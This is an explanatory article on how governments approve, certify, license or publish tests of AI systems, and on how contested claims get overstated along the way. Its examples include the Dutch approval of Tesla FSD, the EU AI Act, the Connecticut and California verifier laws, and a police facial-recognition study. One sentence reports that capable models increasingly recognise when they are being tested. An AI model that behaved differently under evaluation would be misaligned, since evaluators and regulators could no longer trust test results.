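# Government endorsement and certification of contested claims about AI safety and capability

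## How a government comes to vouch for a claim about AI

Governments can lend their authority to claims about artificial intelligence (AI) by approving products for sale, licensing the firms that inspect them, buying software, publishing test scores or making speeches. Official backing means any act by which a state body puts its authority behind a claim. Some of these claims are safety claims, which state that a system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Others are capability claims, which state what a system can do or soon will be able to do. Both kinds are often contested, meaning that informed people dispute them because the available evidence does not settle them. The policy question is which claims a state should vouch for and how much it should know before doing so.

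On 10 April 2026 the Netherlands' vehicle authority, RDW, approved a driver-assistance system from the carmaker Tesla and announced that using it correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety". RDW did not publish the data behind that claim. Six days later the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked for the data. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks, among other things, whether the system adds anything to the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology that EU law already requires.

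RDW gave Tesla permission to put the system on Dutch roads and, at the same time, told the public that the system makes those roads safer. The permission depended on a list of legal requirements. RDW may also have had good evidence for the safety claim, but the public had no way to check.

### The forms of official backing

The forms differ in how far they change what people may lawfully do, and that gives a rough order from strongest to weakest.

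Approval comes first, because a firm often cannot sell without it. Approval is an authority's permission to sell or use a product, and the claim the state makes by granting it can be quite narrow. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in the Dutch parliament in June, formally concludes that the system "meets the applicable requirements". RDW issues about 50,000 such approvals a year, for whole vehicles and for components, and presumably nobody reads most of them as a finding that the product saves lives. Approval means that a product met the requirements, and how demanding those are depends on the rules.

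Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The state is often involved only indirectly. For instance, the standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the international body that wrote it leaves inspecting companies and awarding certificates to private certifiers. The UK Accreditation Service, which vets such certifiers, accredited its first one for this standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft all hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. The accreditor vouches for the certifier, and the certifier vouches for a company's procedures, but neither vouches for how a particular model behaves. The European Union ties market access to a related kind of check called conformity assessment,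 in which either the company itself or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements. The best-known American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has no official certificate.

A state can also designate a private checker and attach a legal benefit to the checker's verdict. California's SB 813 directs the state to qualify and designate independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against goals the state sets, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed it, together with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Supporters have usually wanted the benefit to be protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a scheme in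 which companies would opt into certification in some risk area, such as children's safety, and get some liability protection in return, though the bill's backers were already planning to change the kind of protection.

Other legislatures are considering the same design. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence for verifiers, while the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study of the idea. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a federal discussion draft would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. In all these schemes, the government asserts that the verifier is competent and independent, but makes no finding of its own about any model the verifier later passes. Developers may not make that distinction clear in their marketing.

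A legal presumption requires a court or regulator to treat something as true until someone proves otherwise. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). This assigns the burden of proof without asserting that every model above the threshold is dangerous. Who bears that burden can largely decide a lawsuit. If a state presumed that the developer of a certified chatbot had taken reasonable care, an injured user would have to prove otherwise, mostly from records on the developer's own servers.

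When a government department buys an AI system, the state asserts only that the system suits the department. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* makes this distinction, saying that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Other buyers may still treat a large federal contract as a recommendation.

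A published test result commits the state to even less, namely that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such a grade is not a recommendation. NIST makes a similar distinction in *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on AI measurement, with a disclaimer that identifying a product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement by NIST".

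The last step is an official statement, which can be as small as a choice of word. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order chose "super intelligence" and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the government adopted the name before it had defined it. Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax, which has little to do with measurement (quoted by Lawler, 2026, in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. But the Commerce Department's AI testing centre already has the new term in its full name, which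 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

This ranking by legal force is rough, and it is a poor guide to how much each act claims. If anything, acts with more legal force tend to claim less. An approval has a great deal of force but usually makes a narrow finding, while a president's choice of word has very little force but suggests that machines have already surpassed people. Problems arise when a legally strong act is accompanied by a broad statement, as happened in the Netherlands, because readers will naturally assume the statement has the same authority as the act.

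### From a score to a claim

Each of these acts is supposed to rest on a measurement. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates three things that people tend to confuse. A measurement assigns a value, such as 15 of 20 problems solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An evaluation interprets that value in context, for example by concluding that the system is proficient at competition algebra. A claim goes further, for example that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning, but the score behind it is still 75%.

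At Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the same researchers turned this into a guide for officials, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). Under its three steps, officials first decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence. They then state the claim in full, and finally check whether the evidence supports that claim or only a narrower one. For example, high scores on standardised maths tests are decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but Olympiad scores are much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

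Medicine is where the step from score to claim has the most obvious stakes. Research on medical language models has made claims as strong as "reasoning like a physician", and Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, observe that the usual support is a benchmark built from licensing-exam questions. A score on those questions is a criterion. Fitness to practise medicine is a construct, and a very roomy one. The HAI brief offers five questions for judging the distance between a test and a claim, each with a technical name from the theory of psychological testing. Its own worked example is a science benchmark, but the questions carry over easily enough:

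| Kind of validity | What to ask about the test | What would help connect an exam score to fitness to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all the relevant cases? | Tests of taking a history, following up, and knowing when to refer a patient |
| Criterion | Does it correlate with a standard already known to be sound? | A study showing that higher exam scores go with better results in real cases |
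| Construct | Does it measure the ability in question and not something else? | Reworded and altered questions, to separate reasoning from recall |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Trials in several hospitals, with patients who describe symptoms in their own words |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Follow-up of patients, group by group, after doctors begin to rely on the model |

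A licensing board has much less to go on when a model with no clinical record passes the medical exam than when a human candidate gets the same score. The human candidate has usually also spent years with patients under supervision, and the board knows this, so the exam only has to test what those years leave open.

The exam score still has value. Salaudeen and colleagues insist that a test that cannot support a grand claim may still support a modest one, and that the wider the gap between what someone measured and what they assert, the stronger the evidence has to be. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised scientific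 questions in general needs more evidence than GPQA supplies, and the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is, on that evidence, "unvalidated".

The framework has limits as a tool for regulators. The authors describe their own scoring of GPQA as subjective, and no checklist can determine how much evidence is enough, so someone still has to set the threshold. The framework works well for identifying where the evidence falls short of a claim, so an official who endorses the claim anyway at least does so knowingly.

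### How a claim grows on its way to the people who rely on it

Someone makes a claim about AI based on a measurement, a government endorses the claim through an official act, and people and institutions then rely on that act. The claim can become broader or stronger at each step.

Overstatement is best documented in the step from measurement to claim. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites empirical work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people use them to justify. Evaluators are often modest about their results, but people who summarise those results drop the caveats first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, concludes that results "remain context-dependent and provisional", and it cites a reminder from the US government's testing centre that evaluation should rarely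 be regarded as a solved problem.

An official then has to turn a score with a margin of error into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a licence or apply a legal category. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, benchmarks help decide which models count as posing systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks miss what matters for safety, the classification may reassure people about unsafe systems or burden safe ones. The public can dispute a benchmark it can read, but a June 2026 order in the United States has the National Security Agency use a secret one to classify models as "frontier", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Outsiders would see the classification but not the measurement behind it.

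People then rely on the government's endorsement, and most of them will never read the file behind it. Tesla North, a fan site, headlined its account of the Dutch approval *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026), turning "meets the applicable requirements" into proof of safety. A buyer who sees a label on one product may trust its unlabelled rivals less, even though nobody has compared the products. A court may take a certificate as a sign that the developer was careful.

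Other agencies also rely on official acts, and the resulting growth in a claim's apparent support is harder to spot. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania gave preliminary approvals after the Dutch one. There are now five endorsements, but to the extent that the later four relied on the Dutch file, they add no new evidence.

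A government can come to vouch for an overstated claim through fairly ordinary actions, without anyone lying. A researcher rounds a result up a little, an official drops a condition to fit a press release, and a purchasing manager reads the press release.

### Why an unsupported claim is not the same as a false one

The road-safety group that wrote to RDW said the agency's statement was hard to reconcile with the available research, which had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving adds to the benefits of mandatory crash-avoidance technology. The group acknowledged that European and American systems differ. It was questioning the support for the statement and did not call it false. The statement could still be true, and RDW could even have had excellent unpublished evidence for it, in which case the claim was well supported only for RDW.

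A claim can be false even when the evidence available at the time supported it, so a careful agency with good data will sometimes back a claim that later fails. A careless agency will sometimes back a true claim by luck. It seems right to judge the official decision by what the agency knew at the time, and to record later discoveries separately.

If an agency endorses claims on the makers' word alone, its endorsement doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones, even when the agency turns out by luck to be right. Suppose it endorses ten claims this way and seven prove true. Each of the seven will seem to vindicate the agency, but it would have endorsed the other three in just the same way. A reader who relied on these endorsements to decide which products to trust would have come away with a false, government-endorsed belief three times out of ten.

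Missing evidence can count against a claim, but only if someone has looked for it. If several studies were large enough to detect a benefit and found none, the claim starts to move from "unsupported" toward "probably false". The word "unproven" covers both claims that have failed such tests and claims that nobody has tested, and much of the argument over AI claims is about which kind they are.

### Three positions

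People who accept all of this still disagree about what governments should do. Supporters of early certification want states to certify AI systems now, using existing tests, because buyers and courts will rely on something anyway and an imperfect certificate is better than a company's word. Others want the state to test models and publish the results without certifying the models, so that readers can judge for themselves what a score is good for. A third group wants the state to withhold its backing until outsiders can check the evidence, because an endorsed claim is hard to dislodge even after the evidence turns against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) comes close to this view when it argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Much of the disagreement is about facts, particularly how often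 current tests pass bad systems and how readily governments withdraw endorsements.

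## The case for certifying AI systems now

Supporters of early certification argue that buyers have no good way to tell which developers take safety seriously. A hospital choosing between two AI products can read both brochures, but each will describe a responsible company, and the hospital cannot inspect the training data or rerun the safety tests. It therefore has no reason to pay more to a developer that has spent years on safety than to one that only talks about it.

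Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a paper for the Digital Trust Council. They draw mainly on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of a "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount all of them equally, so better products stop being profitable. As evidence they cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The survey is small and covers one profession, but its results fit the theory, since these investors would apparently favour more responsible companies if they could identify them.

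Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that developers cannot solve the problem by publishing more, because disclosure disadvantages honest developers most. A company that documents its system's flaws gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a list of its weaknesses, while a rival that publishes little avoids that exposure. Readers also cannot check what a company chooses to disclose, or count on its internal safety staff to stay in place. Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division.

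An outside certifier could examine an AI system's flaws and publish only a verdict. The verdict would sometimes be wrong, but supporters think it would still be more reliable than the developer's unchecked word. Whether they are right depends on how often the certifier is wrong.

### A market with and without a mark

Suppose half the AI systems on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply. An unsafe one is worth 40 and costs less than 40 to supply. Buyers know these figures but cannot tell which systems are safe, and competition among buyers pushes the price up to what an average system is worth.

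Without a certification mark, buyers pay 70, the value of the average system. Sellers of safe systems lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers soon realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. The market loses the 20 of value that each sale of a safe system would have created for buyer and seller to share.

Now suppose a certifier gives a mark to every safe system and, by mistake, to 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 60 get the mark, 50 of them safe and 10 unsafe. A marked system is worth 90 on average, and sellers of safe systems can stay in business. More generally, if the false-pass rate (the share of unsafe systems that a certifier lets through) is *f*, a marked system is worth (100 + 40*f*) / (1 + *f*) on average.

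| False-pass rate | Share of marked systems that are safe | Average worth of a marked system | What happens to safe sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 90 | They stay and earn 10 a sale |
| 50% | 67% | 80 | They break even |
| 80% | 56% | about 73 | They leave |
| 100% (the same as no mark) | 50% | 70 | They leave |

In this example, safe systems stay on sale even if the certifier passes nearly half of all unsafe ones. But the break-even false-pass rate depends on the starting mix, and it drops from one in two to one in six if only a quarter of systems are safe. The example also assumes that the certifier never fails a safe system and charges nothing. At a false-pass rate of 20%, a fee of more than 10 a sale would drive the safe sellers out again.

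A more serious assumption is that buyers know the false-pass rate. Suppose they believe it is 20% when it is 80%. They pay 90 for marked systems that are worth about 73 on average. Out of 100 systems, 90 have the mark, and 40 of those are unsafe. Buyers overpay for the unsafe ones by 2,000 in total and gain 500 on the safe ones, for a net loss of 1,500. Without the mark, they would have paid 40 for systems worth 40.

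The error would also be hard to notice. At a price of 90 the safe sellers stay in business, so the market looks healthy, and most of the money buyers lose goes to the sellers of unsafe systems. So an imperfect mark helps buyers only if they know roughly how imperfect it is. Supporters rarely state this condition, but it makes their case depend heavily on the accuracy of present tests, which many researchers doubt.

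### Who would award the mark

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want an independent body with no stake in the AI industry to award certification. The scheme would be voluntary, but they expect large customers to make it matter. Their precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law imposed it, but it became close to compulsory after business customers began to demand it from suppliers. Governments could create similar demand for AI certification through their own purchasing rules.

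Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments for governing AI and found that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gives consumers a recognised public mark. None requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. They want certificates to cover benefit as well as safety, which would make the certified claim much broader, and so harder to support.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the state a larger role. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, a developer that such a scheme would regulate. They think legislatures are too slow to turn public goals into technical requirements for AI. Industry standards bodies are better at technical detail, but in their view those bodies should not decide what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. They contrast this with the safety standards a private institute wrote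 in 1836 for steam boilers, which used to explode on American riverboats. Preventing explosions was an uncontroversial goal, so it did not need a vote.

They propose dividing the work between government and private firms. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence to regulate, private firms must show that their methods achieve that outcome. Car makers must hire a licensed firm, but they can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, already made a regulator's licence depend on meeting the government's outcomes.

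Companies would pay the private regulators that judge them, so the scheme depends heavily on the licence. Hadfield and Clark intend the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence holds all of them to the required level of quality. This seems plausible where officials can count the outcome, as they can with road accidents. It is less plausible for rare disasters, because a regulator with a useless method would have the same clean record as a good one until a disaster happened. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI.

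### How a system gets a CE marking under the EU AI Act

The European Union has already legislated for a full conformity procedure, although most of it does not apply yet. What the procedure requires depends on the system's risk class. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device. Most other systems need no conformity assessment. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the codes of practice for them create no presumption of conformity. A hiring tool would therefore need a CE marking, but the frontier model it was built on would not.

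The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as accuracy, robustness and good data. At the European Commission's request, European standards organisations are supposed to translate these into detailed technical specifications called harmonised standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A provider can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show that its system complies without the benefit of that presumption.

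The maker of the hiring tool then carries out the assessment alone, by checking its own system and paperwork against the requirements. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body, which is an outside checker that a member state has designated. A medical device goes through the procedure in the medical-device rules, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

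Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The letters look the same whether an outside body or the company itself checked the system. An identification number beside them shows that a notified body took part, but few buyers are likely to know this. Any seller can print a self-awarded mark, so it separates safe systems from unsafe ones only if sellers fear the penalty for a false declaration. Much of the marking's value will therefore depend on how well authorities police systems after sale.

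These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In that law, the EU explained that both the standards and the national authorities were late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so as of December 2026 the Act does not yet require any provider to complete the procedure. In the meantime, notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI in those products, subject to conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

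Most older systems will be exempt from certification. If a company lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model uncertified as long as the design stays the same. Providers change AI products often, so the exemption may not last long for many of them. Still, buyers will see marked and unmarked systems side by side for some time, and they will learn little about a system's safety from the lack of a marking.

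### Connecticut's pilot and the question of legal protection

Connecticut's approach is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which Governor Ned Lamont signed as HB 5222 in June 2026, creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. California's SB 813 also provides for private checkers of this kind. The relevant section of the Connecticut act takes effect on 1 October 2027, so there are no approved verifiers yet.

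A would-be verifier applies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection and must describe the harms it will check for, how it will measure them, and how it will avoid conflicts of interest. The department may approve at most five applicants. Developers can then volunteer their models for verification. The verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a verified model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the developer makes a material change to it, for instance to its training data or intended use. The department can also remove a verifier, for example if a material flaw in the verifier's methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to check for.

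Hadfield and Clark wanted an elected government to set the acceptable level of risk, but the Connecticut law they inspired departs from their model in this respect. Under the enacted text, each applicant seeking approval as a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Two approved verifiers could therefore use different definitions. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, described the scheme differently, as checking products against safety standards that the state sets.

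Developers get a modest benefit in return. Suppose an organisation verifies a chatbot for the risk of self-harm, and an injured user later sues the developer. The developer may offer the verification as evidence, because the claim is a private one for personal injury and concerns a harm that the verification covered. The Act does not specify how much weight the court should give it. The developer cannot use the verification if the attorney general brings an enforcement action. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), reads the Act as also making it inadmissible if the developer acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

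Earlier proposals offered developers more protection. An earlier draft of SB 5, another bill before the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), included a "safe harbor" that would have given companies some protection under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed approved guidelines. The reasoning is that few developers will pay for a voluntary inspection that brings them nothing. But legal protection also makes a wrong verdict more harmful. If verification is only evidence, a court can weigh it against the other evidence. A presumption in the developer's favour would be harder to overcome, and full immunity would end the case even if the verifier had made an obvious mistake. Connecticut's limited version looks like a sensible place to start while nobody knows how often verifiers pass systems that should fail.

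The pilot may not reveal those rates in time. The department must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after the section takes effect, and must run the pilot within its existing budget. The programme ends on 31 March 2031.

### Compulsory audits and licences

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because the audits are mandatory, they also cover careless developers that might not volunteer for them.

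*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, became a model for Illinois and New York. California relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain powers to verify those disclosures. If Illinois auditors measure a developer against a plan that the developer wrote, a good result will show that the company kept its promises, but not that the promises were adequate.

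A licensing law would go further than an audit duty by barring a developer from releasing a frontier model until it had satisfied an authority that the model was safe enough. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so a model would stay off the market if the evidence of its safety was unclear. Under a voluntary scheme, by contrast, a developer that cannot prove its model safe can still sell it without a mark. Under ordinary liability law, an injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective or the company careless.

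The market example suggests why someone who favours certification might want to go this far. In it, people who buy an unmarked, unsafe system pay 40 and get something worth 40 to them, so they have no complaint. But if that system helps a stranger make a weapon, the low price does not compensate the victims, who took no part in the sale. A mark protects buyers by informing them, but it does much less for everyone else, because a buyer who will not suffer the harm may be happy with the cheap option.

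Hadfield and Clark come close to proposing licensing in their example about biological weapons. The government would set a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license these companies under a principle, for example that their testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to attempts to get help with toxin weapons. If regulators held developers to that standard, doubt about a model's safety would count against releasing it. The EU also puts the initial burden on providers of high-risk systems, who must document that their systems conform to the rules before they sell them, although for most of the listed uses providers assess their own conformity.

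The drawback of licensing is that wrongly failing a safe model keeps it from the public, whereas the same mistake by a voluntary certifier only denies the developer a certification mark. It is also very hard to prove that a general-purpose system will never do something, so an authority that demanded proof might license nothing. It would have to accept weaker evidence, and the public would probably still take the licence as a finding that the model is safe.

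### Certifying before the standards are ready

The obvious objection is that nobody has standards good enough to certify against. The EU's postponement is fairly strong evidence for this, since the EU wanted to begin and could not. More evidence comes from Papakonstantinou and colleagues' own complaints that current evaluations test models in isolation and that capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

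Writing standards quickly does not help much. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI whose requirements include a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is asked from this bank, and no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions. Any official can apply such a rule, but Hadfield and Clark note that its effect on the systems' quality is unknown.

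Supporters argue that a certificate's claims can be limited to what the evidence supports. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a tiered scheme. The lowest tier would require material that many developers already produce, such as red-team results and incident records, verified by an outsider. Higher tiers would require evidence of good results in actual use, and the scheme's managers would revise the thresholds as measurement improved. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, already works roughly like this, with four levels that a building can reach without being perfect in every category. Medicine also ranks evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials, and still gives some weight to evidence weaker than a trial.

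Certificates can also expire. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. That is a long time when developers replace their leading models within months. Connecticut's rule, which calls for reassessment when a model materially changes, seems better suited to AI, as long as developers report their changes.

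Supporters add that waiting is also risky. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. However, they recommend a milder measure than certification. They favour laws that make developers disclose evidence and let officials verify it, partly to provide a basis for later rules.

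Tiers and expiry dates answer the objection that certification must wait for perfect tests. They do less to prevent the harm in the market example, where buyers lost money because they misjudged the false-pass rate. A buyer who reads a bottom-tier mark as "certified safe" makes the same mistake. Publishing an estimate of the false-pass rate with the mark would remedy this, but the CE marking doesn't include one, and under Connecticut's law applicants submit metrics and targets but not an estimate of how often their process would pass a bad model. A government could estimate the rate by submitting systems with known faults to a verifier and counting how many pass. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for drones, in which officials would test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the systems it oversees.

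## The case for testing and publishing without certifying

A government can also test AI systems without passing or failing them, which avoids the risk of passing a system that should have failed. Under this approach, a state body measures what a system does, publishes its methods and results, and leaves hospitals, insurers or courts to decide whether the results are good enough for their purposes.

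The main argument for this approach is that the same score can justify different decisions. An error rate of 2% may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but far too high for deciding whom to arrest. A certifier has to set one pass mark for everyone or issue a separate certificate for each use, while a buyer who knows the error rate can apply their own standard. Published results are also easier to correct than certificates. If a new version of a system does worse, the testers can rerun the test and publish the new score without having to revoke a certificate.

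Testing institutes already describe their work in roughly these terms. NIST's disclaimer of endorsement is one example. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, said in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive safety assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, has argued that monitoring AI systems after release is "a crucial practice". The research institute Data & Society quoted that remark in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, which criticised a plan to test frontier models before release and objected to relying on a single laboratory check of a few selected models.

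A stronger version of the position would leave the verdict to people who will lose money if they get it wrong. Rune Kvist and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company argued in 2025 that insurers should fill this role, backed by private standards and audits. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for making developers strictly liable for accidents, so that they have to consider the cost before releasing a model. Neither proposal requires the state to publish tests, but published tests would help insurers set premiums and help injured people show what a developer could have known.

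Insurers have little claims history for new kinds of AI, and a court can't make a developer pay more than it has. Like a voluntary mark, leaving the decision to buyers also does little to protect third parties. A passer-by whom a police camera misidentifies as a wanted man did not choose the software and cannot switch to a better one.

Both versions rest on the assumption that officials will treat a published measurement as only a measurement. If they treat it as an endorsement, the state has issued something like a certificate without meaning to, and without the conditions a certifier would have attached. British police use of facial recognition is a good test of the assumption, because the scientists published their results in detail and the police acted on them at once.

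### The 2023 study of police cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality laws in two trials of facial recognition cameras, and the force paused their use. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) then commissioned the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute.

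NPL recruited 405 people from film-extra agencies and the police cadets. In July and August 2022, they walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. NPL then ran the footage through the software twice. The first run used a watchlist that included the participants, to see how often the software recognised them. The second used about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match with a participant was an error. That list was about 20 times as long as any the police had used, because NPL wanted enough errors to study.

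At its default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised participants 89% of the time. It falsely matched them on 0.3% of passes, a total of twelve false matches involving seven people. Mansfield scaled that rate down to about one in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces.

| Match threshold | Correct matches | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
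|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, with looser face detection (the headline setting) | 89% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

White participants made up 45% of the passes, Black participants 29% and Asian participants 26%. At the two lowest thresholds, Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance, with more Black people falsely matched than Asian or White people. He found no statistically significant imbalance at thresholds of 0.60 and above.

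A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. With only seven people to compare, chance could easily produce large differences. Suppose the software falsely matched Asian and Black people twice as often as White people. In a simple comparison of White participants with everyone else, the result would clear the usual 5% bar only if none of the seven was White, which would happen about 9% of the time. A study with this few errors would therefore miss a twofold difference about 91% of the time.

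None of the seven was White. If everyone had been equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance of that would have been about 1.5% (0.55 to the power of seven). This calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it combines Asian and Black participants, a grouping chosen after the result was known, and Mansfield's analysis classed the imbalance as not significant. But these seven cases don't seem to show that the groups fare equally, particularly as the imbalance is clear at slightly lower thresholds.

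NPL also published estimates for a realistic London watchlist of 10,000 faces, based on its tests with still photographs. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimated false-match rate was about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,700 for Black women and one in 4,600 for Asian men. It was below one in 10,000 for White men, White women and Asian women. These estimates also rest on very few errors, but they don't suggest that the rates are equal across groups.

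There were enough correct matches to compare groups. The software recognised 91% of Asian participants, 89% of White participants and 86% of Black participants, but these differences were not statistically significant. The rate for Black women was 83%, and this result narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Age did make a significant difference, with the software recognising 84% of participants under 21 and 93% of those over 42. Mansfield attributed the lower rate partly to crowding, since most of the young participants came on the busiest day, when taller people may have hidden them from the cameras.

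Mansfield's study went partway from measurement to verdict. It set three criteria for calling a system "equitable", and meeting any one was enough. The second was that the variation between groups was not statistically significant, which is easier to meet the smaller the study is. The third, that any difference should be too small to matter in practice, is much more useful, because at a high threshold false alerts may be so rare that even a large relative difference affects few people. Mansfield said something close to this, adding that if the police chose settings that allowed more false alerts, these would probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

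### How the police used the result

NPL's report came out on 5 April 2023, and South Wales Police announced the same day that it was bringing the cameras back. Sims reproduced both forces' statements in a security trade magazine. The Met said that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 0.60 or above and added, "This means performance was the same across race and gender." The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that performance was the same. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, called the study "certainly large enough" to reveal any differences between groups.

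The chief constable of South Wales Police, Jeremy Vaughan, went further and said the study "confirms" that his force's use of the technology does not discriminate by gender, age or race, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). Mansfield had found a significant difference by age in how often the software recognised people, but not in how often it falsely matched them.

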